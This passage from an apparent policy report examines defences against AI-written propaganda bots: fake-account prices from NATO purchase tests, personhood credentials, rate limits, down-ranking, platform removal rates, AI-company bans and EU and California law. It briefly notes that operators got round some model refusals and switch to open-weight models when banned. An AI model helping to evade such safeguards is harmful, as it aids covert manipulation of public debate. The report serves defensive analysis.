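Operators can also skip the verification by buying ready-made accounts, sometimes for less. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake accounts and engagement to test platforms' defences. Its latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), found accounts on sale for an average of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram and 1.3 on X. A thousand X accounts would cost about €13, though accounts this cheap may not last long.

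An account on VKontakte, a Russian social network, cost about 72 cents, after the largest price rise of any platform in the test. Russia's law on registering accounts may explain part of the increase. VKontakte also requires advertisers to pass government-supervised identity checks. Strict controls may therefore make fake accounts scarce, but they can also help the Russian state find its critics.

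In 2007 South Korea, a democracy, began requiring large websites to confirm the identity of anyone who posted. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year. The court found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. People who run fake accounts can also use stolen identities to open more.

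Personhood credentials are meant to avoid such a list. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and signs a secret number on that person's phone without seeing it.
2. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a validly signed number, without revealing which one.
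3. The phone combines the secret number with the website's name to make a code. The code is always the same on that site, so the site can refuse a second account, but it is different on every other site, so companies can't match their users.

An operator who wants 1,000 accounts would then need 1,000 people's credentials. If people rented them out for $20 each, the bill would be $20,000, about four times the bill for Japanese phone numbers. A ban would also be harder to get round, because the same person couldn't sign up again. The operation would be harder to keep secret too, since any of the 1,000 people could talk to a journalist.

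People can still sell their credentials or have them stolen, and someone with a genuine credential can let software write every post. A government that issues credentials can also give its own propagandists as many as they want. Platforms would have to decide which issuers to trust, and rejecting a government's credentials would shut out its ordinary citizens too.

Researchers have little evidence yet of how credentials would affect propaganda on a large platform. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give each person one credential, and privacy regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop or delete data. EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, which people may use under a pseudonym. If platforms accept these wallets as proof of personhood, researchers could compare threads with and without such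 checks.

### Slowing, hiding and labelling posts

A rate limit caps how often an account can post, which forces an operator to buy more accounts. If a platform lets new accounts post ten replies a day, an operator needs 5,000 accounts to post 100,000 replies in a weekend. Verifying them would cost $500 at the British price and $24,650 at the Japanese one. An operator who can spread the replies over 100 days needs only 100 accounts, so rate limits work best against campaigns with a deadline. They also restrict genuine new users who want to post a lot, though platforms can relax the limit as an account builds up a normal history.

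Down-ranking means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. It can raise the cost of each view far more than any SIM rule. In the earlier example, a text campaign that cost $8,210 got two million views, or about $4.10 per thousand. If the platform cut those views by 90%, the price would rise to $41 per thousand. Achieving the same increase through phone numbers alone would require each verification to cost about $74, fifteen times the Japanese average.

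A bot operator may take longer to notice down-ranking than a ban, which is useful, but a real user whose comments reach nobody may not notice either, and so has no reason to appeal. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a platform is hiding bots or unpopular opinions. It would help if platforms published how often reviewers reverse down-ranking decisions, especially with separate figures for different political groups.

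Labels leave a post visible and give readers information about the account. In November 2025, X began to show on each profile the country or region where it believes the account is based. Users quickly found accounts that posted about American politics as if from the United States but were labeled as based in other countries. X also showed where each account was created, but soon removed this because the data was unreliable for older accounts. The country shown can also be wrong if the user is traveling or uses a VPN, which routes traffic through another location.

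Even a small error rate in country labels can mislead investigators. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss the stadium, 50 of them are run from abroad, and X wrongly labels 1% of the others as foreign. About 100 local accounts would then look foreign, twice the number actually run from abroad. The Cambridge team supports country labels but found that many vendors sell ways around them. Marta's account would get an accurate local label without such a workaround, because the consultancy's office is in the town she claims to live in.

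### How much platforms remove

NATO's purchase experiments are the best public evidence on removals because the researchers know which engagement is fake. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues created 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought followers, likes, comments, shares and views from ten vendors. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement. They counted how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts the platforms had removed after five weeks.

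| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Bought engagement left, 2024 | Bought engagement left, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | almost 100% | 68% or 83% |

The report's summary puts X's account removals at about half, but the reported average for all seven platforms, 50.4%, is consistent only with 82% for X. The new edition gives that average as 13% in the 2024 experiment. The report also gives two different figures for the share of bought engagement still online on TikTok in 2025. Depending on which is used, the simple average for the six platforms in both rounds fell from 89% to either 67% or 69%.

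This is an improvement, but removing an account doesn't always remove its likes and other engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts but none of their engagement, and likes from deleted VKontakte accounts stayed visible. A reader who sees 500 likes under a comment can't tell that half of them came from deleted accounts. Platforms could fix this fairly easily by subtracting a removed account's likes from the total.

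Platforms also need to remove fake engagement quickly. Vendors delivered about 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96% the year before. If a council votes that week, a clean-up four weeks later comes too late to affect the decision. Reporting accounts doesn't speed up removal much. Five days after the researchers reported a sample, no platform had removed more than a quarter of it, and X had removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed fake engagement from the posts the researchers reported, but left similar engagement on others. Investigators should therefore report every account and post they can link to a network, not just a few examples.

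Better removal should make fake engagement more expensive, because vendors have to replace what they lose. Less bought engagement survived on X than on any of the other six platforms, and X's standard package of likes, comments, views and followers became the most expensive. Bluesky, where all the bought engagement survived, was the cheapest. But prices on Facebook fell even as it removed more, and X's higher prices don't extend to views, which still sell at €10 for 156,000.

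The experiment tests cheap commercial bots, which may differ from the accounts a careful state operator builds. There is some overlap with propaganda, though, since some of the accounts that liked the researchers' posts also promoted content about China's military strength or followed Indian politicians. The test purchases were also small. In the previous edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) thought that small scale had probably helped their experiment escape detection, and warned that operators could split large campaigns into small ones for the same reason.

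Removing a whole network sets an operator back more than removing the same number of accounts one by one, because no accounts are left to promote the replacements. Removal works best when it happens early. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network in which invented experts wrote posts and a second tier of accounts spread them. The network began targeting English speakers in summer 2025. Meta removed it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a genuine audience among them, and its operators lost several months' work along with the accounts.

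Platforms don't always have a good reason to look for networks of fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often can't tell the accounts are fake, so they don't leave. They suggest continuous monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits. Advertisers who pay for views by bots also have an interest in those audits.

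Paid advertising is another weak point. The NATO team bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up for X. For €130, its advertisements got 206,234 views, at about 63 cents per thousand. There are far fewer advertisers than users, and they already have to pay, so checking their identities would burden fewer people than checking everyone's.

Vendors also need to receive payments, which are mostly in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the experiment's ten payments, because payment services had mixed the rest with other customers' money. It estimated that one vendor, apparently Russian, received about $265,000 over two years. That is only about $11,000 a month, so losing access to a payment service for a few weeks could hurt a vendor more than losing a few thousand accounts.

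### Bans by AI companies

An AI company can close the accounts of customers who use its models for propaganda, but the direct cost to the operator is small. At Musser's average of $6.84 for each new start, replacing all 29 of the Bangladeshi operator's Claude accounts would have cost about $200. Refusals by the models also slow operators down, though the people behind the Malaysian platform got round some of them.

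When an AI company bans an operator, the ban does more damage if the company also warns the platforms where the posts appear. The operator then loses accounts with followers and a history, which take much longer to replace than access to a model. OpenAI's information about the "International Burke Institute" had this effect. A company may sometimes learn more by watching an account for a while before closing it, although the campaign continues in the meantime.

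Open-weight models limit what AI providers can do to stop propaganda bots, because an operator who is banned or refused can switch to one. Stopping new releases wouldn't change that, since the existing models already write good enough comments and nobody can recall them.

Some of these models are so large that an operator may have to rent computers to run them, and the rental company can end the contract if it learns of the abuse. But smaller models run on an ordinary desktop. Bans by AI companies therefore mainly catch operators who value convenience, as many evidently still do, and can't replace action by the platforms that distribute the posts.

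### The law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act has the widest effect on platforms. It requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including the risk from fake accounts and automated manipulation. If they don't comply, they face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require them to find every fake account, and these duties don't apply to Bluesky because it is too small.

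In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It objected to X's paid blue ticks, which could mislead users about whether anyone had verified an account, and to obstacles X created for researchers. Whether the law has reduced fake engagement is less clear. According to the 2024 NATO report, EU rules had probably made little difference to its results. Removals rose sharply in 2025, but the largest rise was on VKontakte, where EU rules are unlikely to be the cause.

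The same Act gives qualifying researchers access to public data from the largest platforms. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks in the EU. They could use this data to check a platform's claims about a network it removed, though applications take time and most journalists don't qualify. The United States has no comparable federal law, so researchers there depend largely on what companies choose to share or sell.

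The EU's AI Act imposes other duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. If an AI system talks to people, the company behind it must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, with a few extra months for systems that were already on sale. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

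A covert operator is unlikely to comply with the duty to disclose, so the duties on AI companies probably matter more. Those duties also cover open-weight systems, but someone who runs a model privately can leave out the marking. The exception for reviewed text also makes investigators' work harder. A consultancy whose staff check every post could argue that it meets the review half of the condition, but meeting the other half by publicly accepting editorial responsibility would reveal who was behind Marta.

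California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot, and platforms have no duty to look for violations. Even if the stadium were in California, the law would probably not cover the campaign. An employee writes Marta's posts, so she isn't a bot, and the sixty bots that repost her are used to influence a council decision rather than an election.

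### Anonymity, exclusion and wrongful removal

Dissidents and troll farms both want untraceable accounts, so rules that make such accounts scarce harm both. The harm to dissidents is worst where the government runs the propaganda. Identity rules there could expose critics without raising the troll farm's costs. The government can supply its own staff with SIM cards and identity documents, while a critic who registers a phone number reveals their name to the authorities.

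Dissidents usually need only one account, while most fabricated consensus needs many. Rate limits, down-ranking of coordinated posts and removal of whole networks use this difference to limit manipulation without asking for anyone's name. Personhood credentials can do the same if people trust the issuer and can still post without one. But if platforms show verified users' posts first, a dissident who is afraid to apply for a credential can still post but will have few readers. X's option to show a region instead of a country also protects anonymity, but the protection is weaker and may not be enough for someone from a small community in exile.

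Identity checks also exclude people without papers. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity, and others share a phone or can't risk contact with officials. Allowing charities or community groups to vouch for people would help, but dishonest operators could get vouched for too. These problems are a good reason to limit strict checks to advertisers and administrators of large Pages, and not require them for ordinary commenting.

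Removals inevitably affect some genuine users. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. Meta calls this percentage a measure of precision, which is normally calculated as a share of removals, but its figure is a share of all content posted. If a platform removed 1% of 100 billion posts, and wrongful removals made up 0.1% of all posts, it would have wrongly removed 100 million posts, or one in ten of those it took down.

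The Digital Services Act partly remedies this by generally requiring platforms to tell users in the EU why they removed or down-ranked a post, and by requiring all but the smallest platforms to allow appeals. Appeals are most useful to people who can prove their identity, so the dissident is again at a disadvantage. Human reviewers can reduce that problem by checking whether an account deceives anyone about its identity, since using a pseudonym is not evidence of deception.

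Governments may also use rules against bots to silence opponents. They already have considerable power over what platforms show. Meta restricted more than 27 million pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2025, though much of that was automatic blocking in a few countries, and the figure isn't specific to bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could enforce badly designed rules selectively to punish platforms they dislike. They propose commercial penalties instead, such as excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. That would shift some power from governments to the few companies that run those markets, which are also open to political pressure.

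Rules based on behaviour are safer than rules based on opinion, but they aren't automatically neutral, as the detectors' uneven errors in the *TeleTwin* test showed. Platforms could publish error rates for different political groups and give independent researchers the evidence behind each large removal. A government that falsely called the stadium's three hundred opponents a botnet would then have to persuade researchers who could examine the accounts themselves.
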